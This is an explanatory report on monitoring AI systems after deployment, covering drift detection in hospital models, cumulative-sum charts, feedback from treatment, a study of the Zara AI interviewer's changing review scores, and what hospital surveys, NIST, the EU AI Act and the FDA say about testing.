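The paper reports that updating the model during the pandemic raised its AUROC by 0.44 over the locked model. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. Such a low score is unlikely, because the paper also reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for patients in 2019 and 2020. The decimal point may be misplaced, since 0.044 would be close to the gains of 0.04 to 0.05 from training on data from several hospitals, but that is a guess, and there seems to be no published correction. The study is some evidence that updating helped,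 but a hospital shouldn't use the 0.44 to decide whether updating is worth the cost.

There is also reason to doubt that a locked model of this kind gets worse so quickly. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the Toronto study, also predicted death within 14 days among general internal medicine patients. They trained a model on data from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year, and it lost little or no accuracy.

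The alarm needs no labels, but a hospital can't retrain the model on recent patients until it knows which of them died. It might therefore detect a change in its patients within two weeks but have to wait months to correct the model. In the meantime, it could warn staff, adjust the threshold, or switch the model off.

More data did not always help. Training on longer periods made the model overfit and forget earlier patterns. Adding more data from community hospitals steadily worsened the model's results at academic hospitals. An operator that updates on every alarm needs a quick test for each new version. Subasri and colleagues also note that regulators have not clearly defined which parts of an authorised system may change.

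### Why a large shift can be harmless and a small one harmful

A change in the mix of cases affects a model's overall error only if the model does better on some groups than on others. Suppose a model errs on 10% of heart patients and 10% of lung patients. If a ward goes from 80% heart patients to 80% lung patients, a test on the inputs will raise an alarm almost immediately, but the overall error stays at 10%. Now suppose that 3% of patients have their blood tested at a new laboratory that reports results in different units, and the model errs on 70% of them. The overall error rises only from 10% to 11.8%, and 30 unusual records among 1,000 are easy to miss, even though 21 of those 30 patients get a wrong prediction.

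Some harmful changes don't show up in a model's inputs. The Toronto model predicts deaths in hospital, not deaths after discharge. If a hospital began sending dying patients to a hospice a few days earlier, their records up to that point and their predicted risks would look the same, but many of the predictions would be wrong because more of these patients would die outside the hospital. Tests can't detect this kind of change, called concept drift, without data on outcomes.

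Hospitals may also not record the feature that has changed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated shifts in medical images and found that accuracy dropped considerably on poor-quality images and on patients who also had other diseases. If a hospital doesn't routinely record image quality or other diseases, a dashboard of patients' ages and sexes would not show these shifts.

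Nguyen and colleagues tried to build an alarm that responds only to harmful shifts. Their method, D3M, generates many slightly different versions of the model's last layer, all consistent with the training data. On familiar patients, these versions mostly agree with the original model. If they disagree about new patients, the training data no longer determines the answer, and the model is more likely to be wrong. D3M records the highest rate of disagreement in each of many samples of familiar patients and raises an alarm if the rate for new patients exceeds nearly all of these.

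On the hospital data, D3M raised few alarms in the half-years when the model stayed accurate. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added older patients to the test data. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and all the other methods compared detected the change.

The method is less reliable with small samples. On 50 heart patients from different hospitals, D3M detected a harmful shift 69% of the time on average, with large variation between runs, while a simpler test detected it 98% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that some harmful shifts don't raise the disagreement, and that D3M is then little more likely to detect them than to raise a false alarm. A better-trained model makes this failure less likely. D3M can reduce needless alarms, but a hospital that uses it still has to check outcomes.

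### Mistaking a new scanner for a change in disease

An alarm that reports only a difference leaves the hospital to find the cause, which determines the right correction. If a disease has become more common, the model needs recalibrating, as *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) explains. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the disease. When the disease becomes more or less common, software can often restore calibration by adjusting the predicted risks, without retraining the model.

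Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that this adjustment can make calibration much worse if the real cause is a change in the images. They did not test this in that study, but a calculation shows how it could happen.

Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it, and 10% of patients have the disease. It then flags 17% of everyone. Then a new scanner makes all images look more suspicious and the model flags 31%. Software that assumes the images are unchanged looks for the disease rate p that would explain this:

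0.8 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.31, so p = 0.30

The disease rate is still 10%, but the correction estimates that it has tripled and raises every patient's predicted risk, for example from 20% to 49%. The scanner had already made the predicted risks too high, so the correction adds to the error.

Roschewitz and colleagues developed a way to tell the two causes apart without labels. They compare the model's outputs, as the Toronto alarm does, and also the images, using a second neural network that summarises their general appearance. If either test detects a shift, the software estimates the new disease rate and draws a sample of old cases with that rate. If the new images resemble those in the sample, the disease rate explains the shift. If they still differ, the images have changed, and the software checks the outputs again to determine whether the disease rate has changed as well.

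In tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, the method correctly identified a change in disease rate 85% of the time with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. For changes of scanner or image source, it averaged 89% with 500 images (or 250 mammography examinations). It can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, since both change the images. One member of the team works part-time for DeepHealth, the company behind Mia.

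In the same study, a test that used only the AI's outputs detected just 25% of changes in the mix of scanners with 250 mammography examinations, while nearly all the image tests detected at least 80%. The output test was much better at detecting changes in disease rate. The software upgrade in Grampian was visible in recall rates because it sharply raised the AI's scores, but a scanner can also change which women get high scores without changing how many do.

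### Cumulative-sum charts

Once outcomes arrive, a hospital can count the model's errors directly. The difficulty is then to tell a small lasting rise from ordinary variation. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, does this by adding up small excesses from week to week:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is the number of errors in week t, k is the number the hospital tolerates, and h is the alarm limit. In a good week the sum falls, but never below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't hide a later problem.

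Say a hospital checks 100 predictions a week and normally finds 10 errors. It wants to detect a rise to 13, so it sets k halfway between the two, at 11.5. Suppose the true error rate rises from 10% to 13% at the start of week 5.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 9 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| S_t | 0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 16.0 |

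With h set at 6, the hospital gets a false alarm in week 3. If it finds nothing wrong and lets the chart run on, it gets a correct alarm in week 6. With h at 12, there is no false alarm, but the correct alarm doesn't come until week 9. No single week stands out, because chance alone sometimes produces 16 errors when the average is 10.

Over many such charts, the averages are roughly as follows if the weekly counts follow a bell curve:

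| Alarm limit h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise to 13 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 months | 4 weeks |
| 12 | 6 years | 8 weeks |
| 15 | 18 years | 10 weeks |

Raising the limit from 6 to 12 delays detection by four weeks but removes most of the false alarms, a trade-off many hospitals would accept. Raising it to 15 gains little, because few hospitals will use the same model for 18 years. Delayed labels make detection slower still. For a model that predicts death within two weeks, each count is complete at least two weeks late, so detecting the rise with a limit of 12 would take about ten weeks.

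### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Nobody acted on the predictions in the Toronto simulation, so comparing them with the recorded deaths was a fair test. In real use, doctors respond to an alert and may prevent the death it predicted. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without extra care, and the staff save 30 of those 40. The hospital would then record 10 deaths, and the other 90 alerts would look like false alarms. The PPV would appear to be 10%, although 40 of the alerts were correct, and a CUSUM of false alarms would rise fastest on the wards where the model had helped most.

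*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a self-negating feedback loop. Its example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. A high score leads to a follow-up, which prevents the return. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model may learn that such patients are low risk and stop flagging them, so they no longer get the follow-up that kept them well. Conversely, if a high predicted risk of death leads a team to withhold treatment, the patient's death will make the prediction look correct.

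Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), some of whom work at the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined how to monitor a model under these conditions in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. Counting only patients who did not get the extra treatment excludes outcomes the alert could have changed. It also leaves mostly patients with low scores, so their overall error rate is weak evidence of how well the model works for the patients for whom it matters most. As doctors come to trust a model, they treat more of the patients it flags. This changes which patients are left to count, so the error rate can change even if the model is as accurate as before.

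Statisticians can correct for this by giving some untreated patients more weight. If doctors leave one in ten high-risk patients untreated, that patient counts as ten. This works only if the hospital knows accurately how likely doctors are to treat each patient, and that changes with how much they trust the model. If doctors leave only one in 100 untreated, that patient counts as 100, and their outcome alone can decide whether the alarm goes off.

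Feng and colleagues propose checking untreated patients separately at each level of predicted risk. If doctors choose whom to treat using only the score and other recorded information, about 40% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% should have the outcome, however many others the doctors treat. If doctors also treat the patients who look worst at the bedside, the rate among the untreated may be only 25%. The check still works as long as that bias stays constant, because the alarm is triggered by a change from 25%, not by the difference from 40%.

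A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can monitor a deployed model, using an alarm limit that adjusts as the mix of patients changes. In a test on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, the locked version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. The method requires hospitals to keep the patients used for retraining separate from those used for monitoring. It also needs enough untreated patients at high risk. If doctors trust the model enough to treat everyone it flags, the chart has almost no data on the cases where errors would do the most harm.

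A hospital may also want to know whether its predictions are changing outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test for this, OP-AB, and suggests repeating it at regular intervals because the effect may change. The test uses a set number of cases for an experiment. In a hospital, this could mean withholding some alerts, which would be hard to justify for a model that appears to save lives.

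### The case for formal hypothesis tests

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests whose error rates are known in advance. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

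They propose two separate tests. The first asks whether the data have changed, and a hospital can often run it without labels. The second asks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin τ, which the hospital chooses beforehand as the largest fall it can tolerate:

No alarm: M_before − M_now ≤ τ

Alarm: M_before − M_now > τ

M is any measure of performance, such as sensitivity. Because the tests are separate, a harmless shift leads to a closer look rather than unnecessary retraining. An average can hide a fall in M for one group of patients, so Dolin and colleagues also test whether errors have moved from some kinds of patient to others.

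The second test needs labels, and Dolin and colleagues suggest ways to use fewer. A hospital can substitute an earlier outcome, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, or have experts label the cases about which the model is least certain. Both methods have risks. For example, a substitute outcome can itself drift. Dolin and colleagues prefer formal tests to continuous retraining because retraining also needs frequent labels, makes it hard to establish which version of the model caused an error, and can respond to random fluctuations. They leave generative models such as chatbots for later work.

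Their second test is more likely to miss a harmful drop in performance when a hospital labels few cases, because it treats the model as good enough until the data show otherwise. Suppose a model's sensitivity was 80% before deployment and the hospital tolerates a fall of five points. Of the next 40 true cases, the model flags 28, or 70%. If its real sensitivity were 75%, the lowest the hospital accepts, it would do this badly or worse about 28% of the time, so the test raises no alarm.

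A hospital can reverse the assumption and require evidence that sensitivity is still above 75%. To pass, the model would then have to flag at least 35 of the 40 cases. But a model whose sensitivity was still 80% would pass only about one time in six. The hospital would need about 440 labelled cases for that model to pass four times out of five.

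## How long an evaluation of an AI job interviewer stayed valid

Many firms have people judge whether an AI agent handled a conversation well, because there is no record to check this against, as there eventually is for a death predicted in a hospital. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers of AI agents in use or on trial, and 74% of those who answered the question said that people check the output. If the scores change, either the agent or the people scoring it may have changed.

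Zhang and Esposito tried to separate the two in *Reliability of AI Agents* (working paper, October 2026). They studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video call. Zara asks questions suited to the role, follows up on the answers and closes the interview. micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI training and other remote work, maintains Zara and uses it for its own recruitment, so the firm is both vendor and operator. Zara held roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week during the study.

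Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of live interviews in 14 batches, about one a fortnight, from March to August 2026. For each recording they filled in nine short checklists, which covered conversation structure, interruptions, delays before replies, pace of speech, coherence, synchronisation of sound and picture, freezes, audio quality and the outcome of the interview. The average of the nine scores gave an index, which Zhang and Esposito express in standard deviations. Reviewers also gave an overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session. Zhang and Esposito compared the scores with daily counts of support tickets and with the software's change log, which lists three releases that affected live interviews, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. They did not study whether Zara helped micro1 to choose good candidates.

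### A strict reviewer hid an improvement

The raw scores did not improve over the five months. But reviewer A had scored every interview until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took over about half of each batch. In the batches they shared, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. After correcting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the index had risen by 0.53 standard deviations between late March and 10 August.

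For example, suppose reviewers give marks out of 100. Anna scores the whole May batch, and Anna and Ben each score half of the June batch.

| Average mark | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 76 |
| Ben | | 64 |
| All interviews | 70 | 70 |

The overall average hasn't moved, but Anna's marks rose by 6 points, so the agent improved by that much. Ben's marks were 12 points below hers for interviews from the same batch, so he is the stricter marker by 12 points. Because Ben scored half of the interviews, his stricter marking lowered the June average by 6 points and cancelled the improvement. If he had replaced Anna altogether, the average would have dropped to 64, and nobody could have told whether the agent had got worse.

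The same calculation applies to Zara. Reviewer B scored 43% of the 10 August batch, which lowered the batch's average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. Zara had improved by 0.48 since 9 May, when Reviewer A was still working alone, but its raw average had risen by only 0.13.

Subtracting one number from all of B's scores would not have been enough, because the gap between B and A depended on the type of fault. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A about delays, where a reviewer has to judge how long a pause is too long, but the two largely agreed about freezes, which either happen or don't. Although B was stricter on most of the form, B flagged fewer critical failures than A in the same batches.

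The correction assumes that neither reviewer got the harder interviews and that each stayed as strict over time. The second assumption is only roughly true, since the gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 over nine batches, more than chance would explain. B's arrival can't have created the improvement, because A's scores alone also rise, slightly faster than the corrected scores. But they would have risen in the same way if A had gradually become more lenient. micro1 could test this by slipping some of the March recordings into a later batch and having A score them again.

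AI graders need the same check. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models score 2,377 student essays. The models' scores correlated about equally well with human markers' scores, but the strictest model was 219 points harsher than the most lenient on a scale of 0 to 1,000. In all five cases where Sunkavalli compared an older model with its successor, the strictness changed, by up to 133 points. A school that let its grader update would have seen scores rise or fall even if its pupils' writing had stayed the same. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, while detecting the smallest took about 100.

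### The average rose while serious failures increased

Around the April release, the index improved by 0.20 standard deviations while the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points, so a manager who followed only the index would have missed the increase in failures. The smoothed failure rate rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August.

Zara may not have caused some of these failures. If a candidate lost the connection and came back, a fault in the recording system could make a second recording overwrite the first, and a reviewer might then have marked Zara down for a damaged file. Nearly three-quarters of the critical failures involved sound and picture being out of sync. Yet the share of interviews with any sync problem fell from April onwards, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in critical failures unless mild faults became rarer and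 severe ones more common.

Conversation structure improved most clearly. The share of interviews with a fault in it fell from 63% to 23%. Of the nine parts tested, it was the only one whose improvement remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests.

### Changes that no release explains

The largest single rise in the index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last release. Judging by the published gaps between reviewers A and B, about 0.07 of that is probably an artefact of treating B's strictness as constant. B had just joined and was closer to A on 1 June than in any later batch. The remaining 0.27 or so needs another explanation.

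Zhang and Esposito give three possible explanations. Someone at micro1 may have changed a setting that the log doesn't cover. The supplier of the underlying models may have updated one without changing its name. Or the mix of applicants may have changed, as software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May and, from June, fewer applicants came through referrals. The recordings don't include information about the job or the candidate, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

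Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes another way an agent's behaviour can change without a new release. A service that supplied user profiles began to time out, and the agent used old or default values instead. It wrongly approved more requests, while the system logs showed no failures. Pandey reports that such faults took from days to several weeks to find, but the cases come from personal experience and include few measurements.

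### The useful life of a test result

If an agent can change at any time, a test result becomes less informative every week. Zhang and Esposito calculate how long it takes to become useless. Let P₀ be the variance of the firm's estimate just after a test, which reflects how uncertain the firm still is about the agent's true level. Let q be the variance of the agent's unexplained movement in one week. If each week's movement is independent of the last, the variances add, so after s weeks the firm's uncertainty is

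P₀ + q × s

Let D be the smallest change that matters to the firm. The result is out of date when the standard deviation of the uncertainty is as large as D, which means that the variance has reached D²:

P₀ + q × s = D², so s = (D² − P₀) / q

For Zara, the unexplained movement has a standard deviation of 0.086 a week, so q is 0.086², or 0.0074. Zhang and Esposito set D to 0.20, the size of the change around the April release. Their published forecasts imply a P₀ of about 0.003. Then:

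s = (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074 = 5 weeks

This estimate is very imprecise because it uses only 14 batches. q could be much smaller or larger, and the useful life could be anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks. The formula also assumes that the agent drifts a little every week, whereas Zara's index moved in a few steps. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for the jump in late May as well as the three releases, they found no remaining drift. The five-week estimate therefore depends almost entirely on that one unexplained jump, and other firms should not copy it.

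Five weeks is also a generous limit, because by then there is about a one in three chance that the agent differs from the firm's estimate by more than D. To be 95% sure that the difference is no more than D, the firm would need 1.96 standard deviations of its uncertainty to fit within 0.20. With the same values of P₀ and q, that holds for only about one week.

### How often to test

Testing more often costs more, and testing less often means acting on older information. Suppose a firm tests every h weeks and each test costs c. Let κ (the Greek letter kappa) be the weekly cost of one unit of variance in the firm's estimate. Between tests the extra variance grows from zero to q × h, so on average it is half of that, and the total cost per week is

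c / h + κ × (P₀ + q × h / 2)

The first term falls as h grows and the last one rises. If each batch is large enough, P₀ hardly depends on h, and the total is lowest where c / h² = κ × q / 2. The best interval is therefore

h* = √(2c / (κq))

Zhang and Esposito don't calculate h* for Zara because they know neither c nor κ. A rough example is still possible. micro1 paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 per fortnightly batch. Suppose that acting on an estimate that is wrong by 0.20 standard deviations costs the firm $1,000 a week. The formula treats the cost of an error as proportional to its square, so κ is 1,000 / 0.20² = 25,000. With the q from above:

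h* = √(2 × 3,600 / (25,000 × 0.0074)) = √38.9 ≈ 6 weeks

If the same error cost four times as much, the best interval would be half as long, about three weeks. micro1's fortnightly batches would be best if the error cost nearly $10,000 a week. Because of the square root, uncertainty about q affects the best interval less than it affects the useful life. Across the plausible range of q, the best interval in this example runs from 3 to 13 weeks.

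Neither formula covers planned releases, but a firm knows when those happen and can test after each one. For sudden changes like the one in May, micro1 might also have done better to spread the same amount of reviewing over every working day and feed the scores into a cumulative-sum alarm.

### Did candidates complain less?

From May 2026, micro1 also recorded support tickets by category, so Zhang and Esposito could compare the reviewers' scores with candidates' complaints. Candidates filed about 46 interview tickets a day. That number rose slightly between May and mid-September, but the number of interviews roughly doubled, so tickets per interview fell by 7% a month. Interview tickets also fell by 10% a month relative to tickets about other technical problems. That comparison is useful because the same users file both kinds, so a change in how micro1 records tickets should affect both.

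The result depends on which dates are included, however. Both declines are statistically significant when the ticket counts run to mid-September, but the last complete batch of scores is from 10 August. If the counts stop at the end of August, the declines are 4% and 8% a month, and neither is significant. If they also start in June instead of May, the declines are 14% and 18%, and both are significant again, but June began near a peak in complaints.

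Even a firm decline in complaints would only modestly support the corrected scores. The scores improved and the complaints fell fairly steadily over the same months, and two steady trends will match whether or not they share a cause. Many candidates who have a bad interview never complain, perhaps because they still want the job. The ticket counts also began too late to check April's rise in critical failures. Zhang and Esposito claim only that the tickets, unlike the raw scores, point in the same direction as the corrected scores.

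### Test results that nobody acts on

In Zhang and Esposito's model, a test is worth nothing if the firm will do the same thing whatever the result. In their example, a firm suspects two faults, exactly one of which is real, and each is equally likely to be the real one. The real fault would cost the firm 10, and each repair costs 1.

| Repairs the engineers have time for | Expected gain without a test | Gain with a test | Value of the test |
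|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

If a firm that hasn't tested has time for only one repair, it has to guess which to make, and half of the time it gains 10. If it has time for two, it can make both, so testing would save it only one wasted repair. The test is most valuable when engineers have time for some repairs but not all of them.

At micro1, new scores arrived every fortnight, but engineers changed the live version of Zara only three times in five months. The change log contains no reference to a reviewer's finding, and engineers were no more likely to make changes in the week after a batch's scores were ready than at other times. That comparison is weak, because it would usually have shown no difference even if every change had followed a finding by up to three weeks.

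One episode suggests the reviewing could have been useful. Reviewers also scored interviews on a test version of Zara, where engineers were working on reconnecting dropped calls. Their average score for overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June. The fault behind the decline never reached live interviews, though no record shows whether that was because of the scores. The decline was the worst in the study, but it barely showed in the nine-part checklist and was clear only from the question about overall impression.

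An employer that rents an AI interviewer can't rewrite it, but can respond to a bad test result by switching to a human interviewer or going back to an earlier version, if the vendor offers one. If the employer hasn't agreed to either option beforehand, its tests may be of little use.

### One firm and no comparison group

The reviewers scored Zara throughout, so nobody knows how it would have developed without them. Zhang and Esposito say they cannot show that the evaluation caused the improvement. They estimate that micro1 received 428 fewer interview tickets in September than it would have if the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. Assuming each ticket costs $100 to handle, the savings would cover the reviewers' pay if the reviewing caused 18% of that reduction. This calculation leaves out the engineers' time, and the size of the reduction depends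 heavily on which months are compared.

The study also has a conflict of interest. micro1's *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026), an announcement of an online event, introduces Mark Esposito as the firm's chief economist, and Tech Policy Press' *Mark Esposito*, a contributor's biography, lists the same post beside a professorship at Northeastern University. micro1's sales page for Zara also carries a testimonial under Esposito's name. The working paper gives no affiliations under its authors' names. Its main result, that a product with flat scores was really getting better, favours the firm. The rise in reviewer A's own scores makes that result more credible, but A worked for the firm too, so an outside team should score a sample of the recordings.

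Other firms have run the comparisons that the Zara study lacks. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then assessed all the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive. This is much better evidence that an AI interviewer works than anything in the Zara study, but an employer would have to repeat the experiment to learn whether the result held after the agent changed.

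Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, compares new versions of its customer-support agents with old ones in live A/B tests. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, who did the work at the bank, report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) that customer satisfaction rose with all five agents they tested. They use AI graders, but only after human reviewers have reached a minimum level of agreement with one another. For a card-delivery agent, pre-release test scores closely tracked the results with customers. An A/B test also avoids much of micro1's difficulty, because customers rate both versions during the same weeks, so a change in who is rating affects both alike.

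## Who tests after purchase, and what rules and contracts require

micro1 and Nubank develop the agents they use, so they have the staff and the logs to test them. Most operators buy from a vendor, and the best figures on how many of them check what they bought come from American hospitals.

### How many hospitals test on their own patients

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of US hospitals conducted from April to September 2024. About half of the hospitals replied, 2,253 in all. An estimated 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their patient record system. Hospitals using it were asked what share of their models they had evaluated with data from their own hospital or health system.

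| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked at least a few models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Checked all or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Did not know | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| All or most, hospitals in a larger group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| All or most, independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |

Very few hospitals said they had checked nothing, but nearly one in five did not know whether anyone monitored their models after installation. In practice, that may be much the same as not checking them.

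Independent hospitals are falling behind hospitals in a group on testing models for accuracy. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that tested all or most of their models rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in a group and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. The drop could be due to chance, since the independent figure comes from fewer than 200 hospitals, but the gap between the two kinds of hospital is far too wide to be explained that way.

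All these percentages probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. One person, usually the head of IT, answered for each hospital, and the survey didn't define "evaluation" or ask when one took place. A hospital could also count a test its parent group had run elsewhere. Epic's first sepsis model performed so unevenly across hospitals that a test at one hospital in a group may be a poor guide to performance at another.

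A study of the 2023 survey, which covered more than 2,400 hospitals, found that 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. These figures are close to Chang and colleagues' 2023 figures for "all or most" models, so the study probably did not count hospitals that had tested only a few. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins tested more often, as did those that had built their own models. Paige Nong, the lead author, told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients. If so, these hospitals have the most reason to test their models, although they are the least likely to do so.

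Hospitals also have more AI to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% in 2024. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of consultations. A hospital can check a sepsis score against a later diagnosis, but someone has to compare a generated note with what the doctor and patient said.

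### Why operators find monitoring hard

The US standards institute, NIST, asked practitioners what stops them from monitoring AI systems after deployment. For its report NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in spring 2025, with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. They sorted monitoring into six kinds, which the table illustrates with cases from earlier sections.

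| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Recall rates for each X-ray machine |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Mammograms that never reached Mia |
| Human factors | Does it serve the people who use it well? | Nurses with too many sepsis alerts |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Drivers who fool the car-park camera |
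| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Deletion of police watchlists on time |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to society? | Wrongful stops that fall mainly on one ethnic group |

A vendor's acceptance test usually covers little beyond the top row.

Some of the obstacles are technical. Labels arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. The parts of an AI product may run on many servers, so its logs are scattered and hard to reassemble. Staff also use AI through personal accounts, which their employer can't see.

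Vendors and operators also lack information from each other. Participants complained that much of what they needed was proprietary. Vendors often don't know how customers use a model unless the customers tell them, and privacy promises to business customers can stop vendors from sharing activity logs with anyone else.

One participant pointed out that vendors have no incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay extra for them. Others did not know how often to look for anomalies ("Does continuous really mean continuous?" somebody asked) or what to do when they found one.

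Rao and colleagues collected opinions but did not measure how common each obstacle is or test any remedy. The workshops also did not settle who should do the monitoring. Laws and regulators have begun to assign this responsibility, but in different ways.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for vendors and operators of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, biometric identification and medical devices. The high-risk rules were due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing the late arrival of technical standards and of national arrangements for assessing systems. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December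 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

When the rules do apply, they will not clearly require operators to test a system on their own cases. The official summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* lists duties to follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the system, manage its input data, keep logs for at least six months and report risks, but no duty to test locally.

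The article's wording, which activeMind.legal reproduces, makes the monitoring duty weaker than it sounds. Operators must monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", and the vendor writes those instructions. If they didn't mention X-ray software, a hospital could follow them and still miss an upgrade like the one that tripled Mia's recalls in Grampian. Operators must also ensure that the input data they control are representative for the system's purpose. But images from an upgraded machine are still ordinary screening mammograms, so they would probably meet this requirement.

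The duty to keep logs has a similar gap. It covers only logs under the operator's control, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. With a hosted system, the vendor may hold most of the logs.

Vendors have a broader duty. They must run a system that actively collects and reviews data on how their product performs in use, according to *EU AI Act · Article 72*, Agent Liability EU's guide to the Act. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, says this duty has applied to AI inside regulated products since 2 August 2026. The vendor of a medical AI may therefore have to monitor it two years before the Act requires hospitals to do so. Until then, a vendor that needs a hospital's data must rely on other laws or on its contract.

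The Act leaves the vendor and the operator to pay for their own duties. The main trigger for a new assessment, which the vendor must arrange, is a "substantial modification" of the AI system. Guidelines on what counts as substantial are still in preparation, according to a document on IPEX, an exchange for EU parliamentary papers. A change to the X-ray machine would be unlikely to count, since the AI stays the same.

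The 2026 amendment does remove one obstacle to local testing. It lets operators of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias. Essex Police, for example, lacked this information about its watchlists. (Essex itself is outside the EU, as is Grampian.)

### US federal agencies and medical devices

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-21, a memorandum on the use of AI that requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they deploy it and to monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact, roughly, if decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety depend on it. An agency that cannot see the vendor's code or model must test it another way, such as by sending queries to the service and examining the answers.

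This is closer to a local test than anything the AI Act requires of operators. The agency is responsible for it and therefore pays unless its contract says otherwise. Monitoring must cover changes in the system, its use and its data, any of which could be a reason to retest. The other memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases and warns agencies against becoming dependent on one vendor. An agency that cannot leave a vendor will find it hard to enforce its other contract terms.

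The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the makers of medical devices, and its approach to AI concentrates on the changes they make. In a "predetermined change control plan", a vendor describes future updates to its software and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the vendor can make those updates without a new application. Each planned update triggers a retest, which the vendor pays for. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024.

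Such a plan does not require hospitals to repeat the vendor's test. When Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the rules in January 2024 for *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, they knew of no general FDA rule that specifically required manufacturers to monitor performance over time. In September 2025, the agency was still asking the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in real use.

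### What the radiology societies recommend

Brady and colleagues, writing for five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, expect more of operators than the AI Act or the FDA does, though their statement has no legal force. They say a hospital should test an AI on its own data before using it, and again after any relevant change to the AI or to the equipment that works with it. If a full test is not feasible, the hospital should at least compare its scanners, protocols and patients with those in the vendor's test. For example, a children's hospital should be very cautious with an AI that its vendor tested only on adults.

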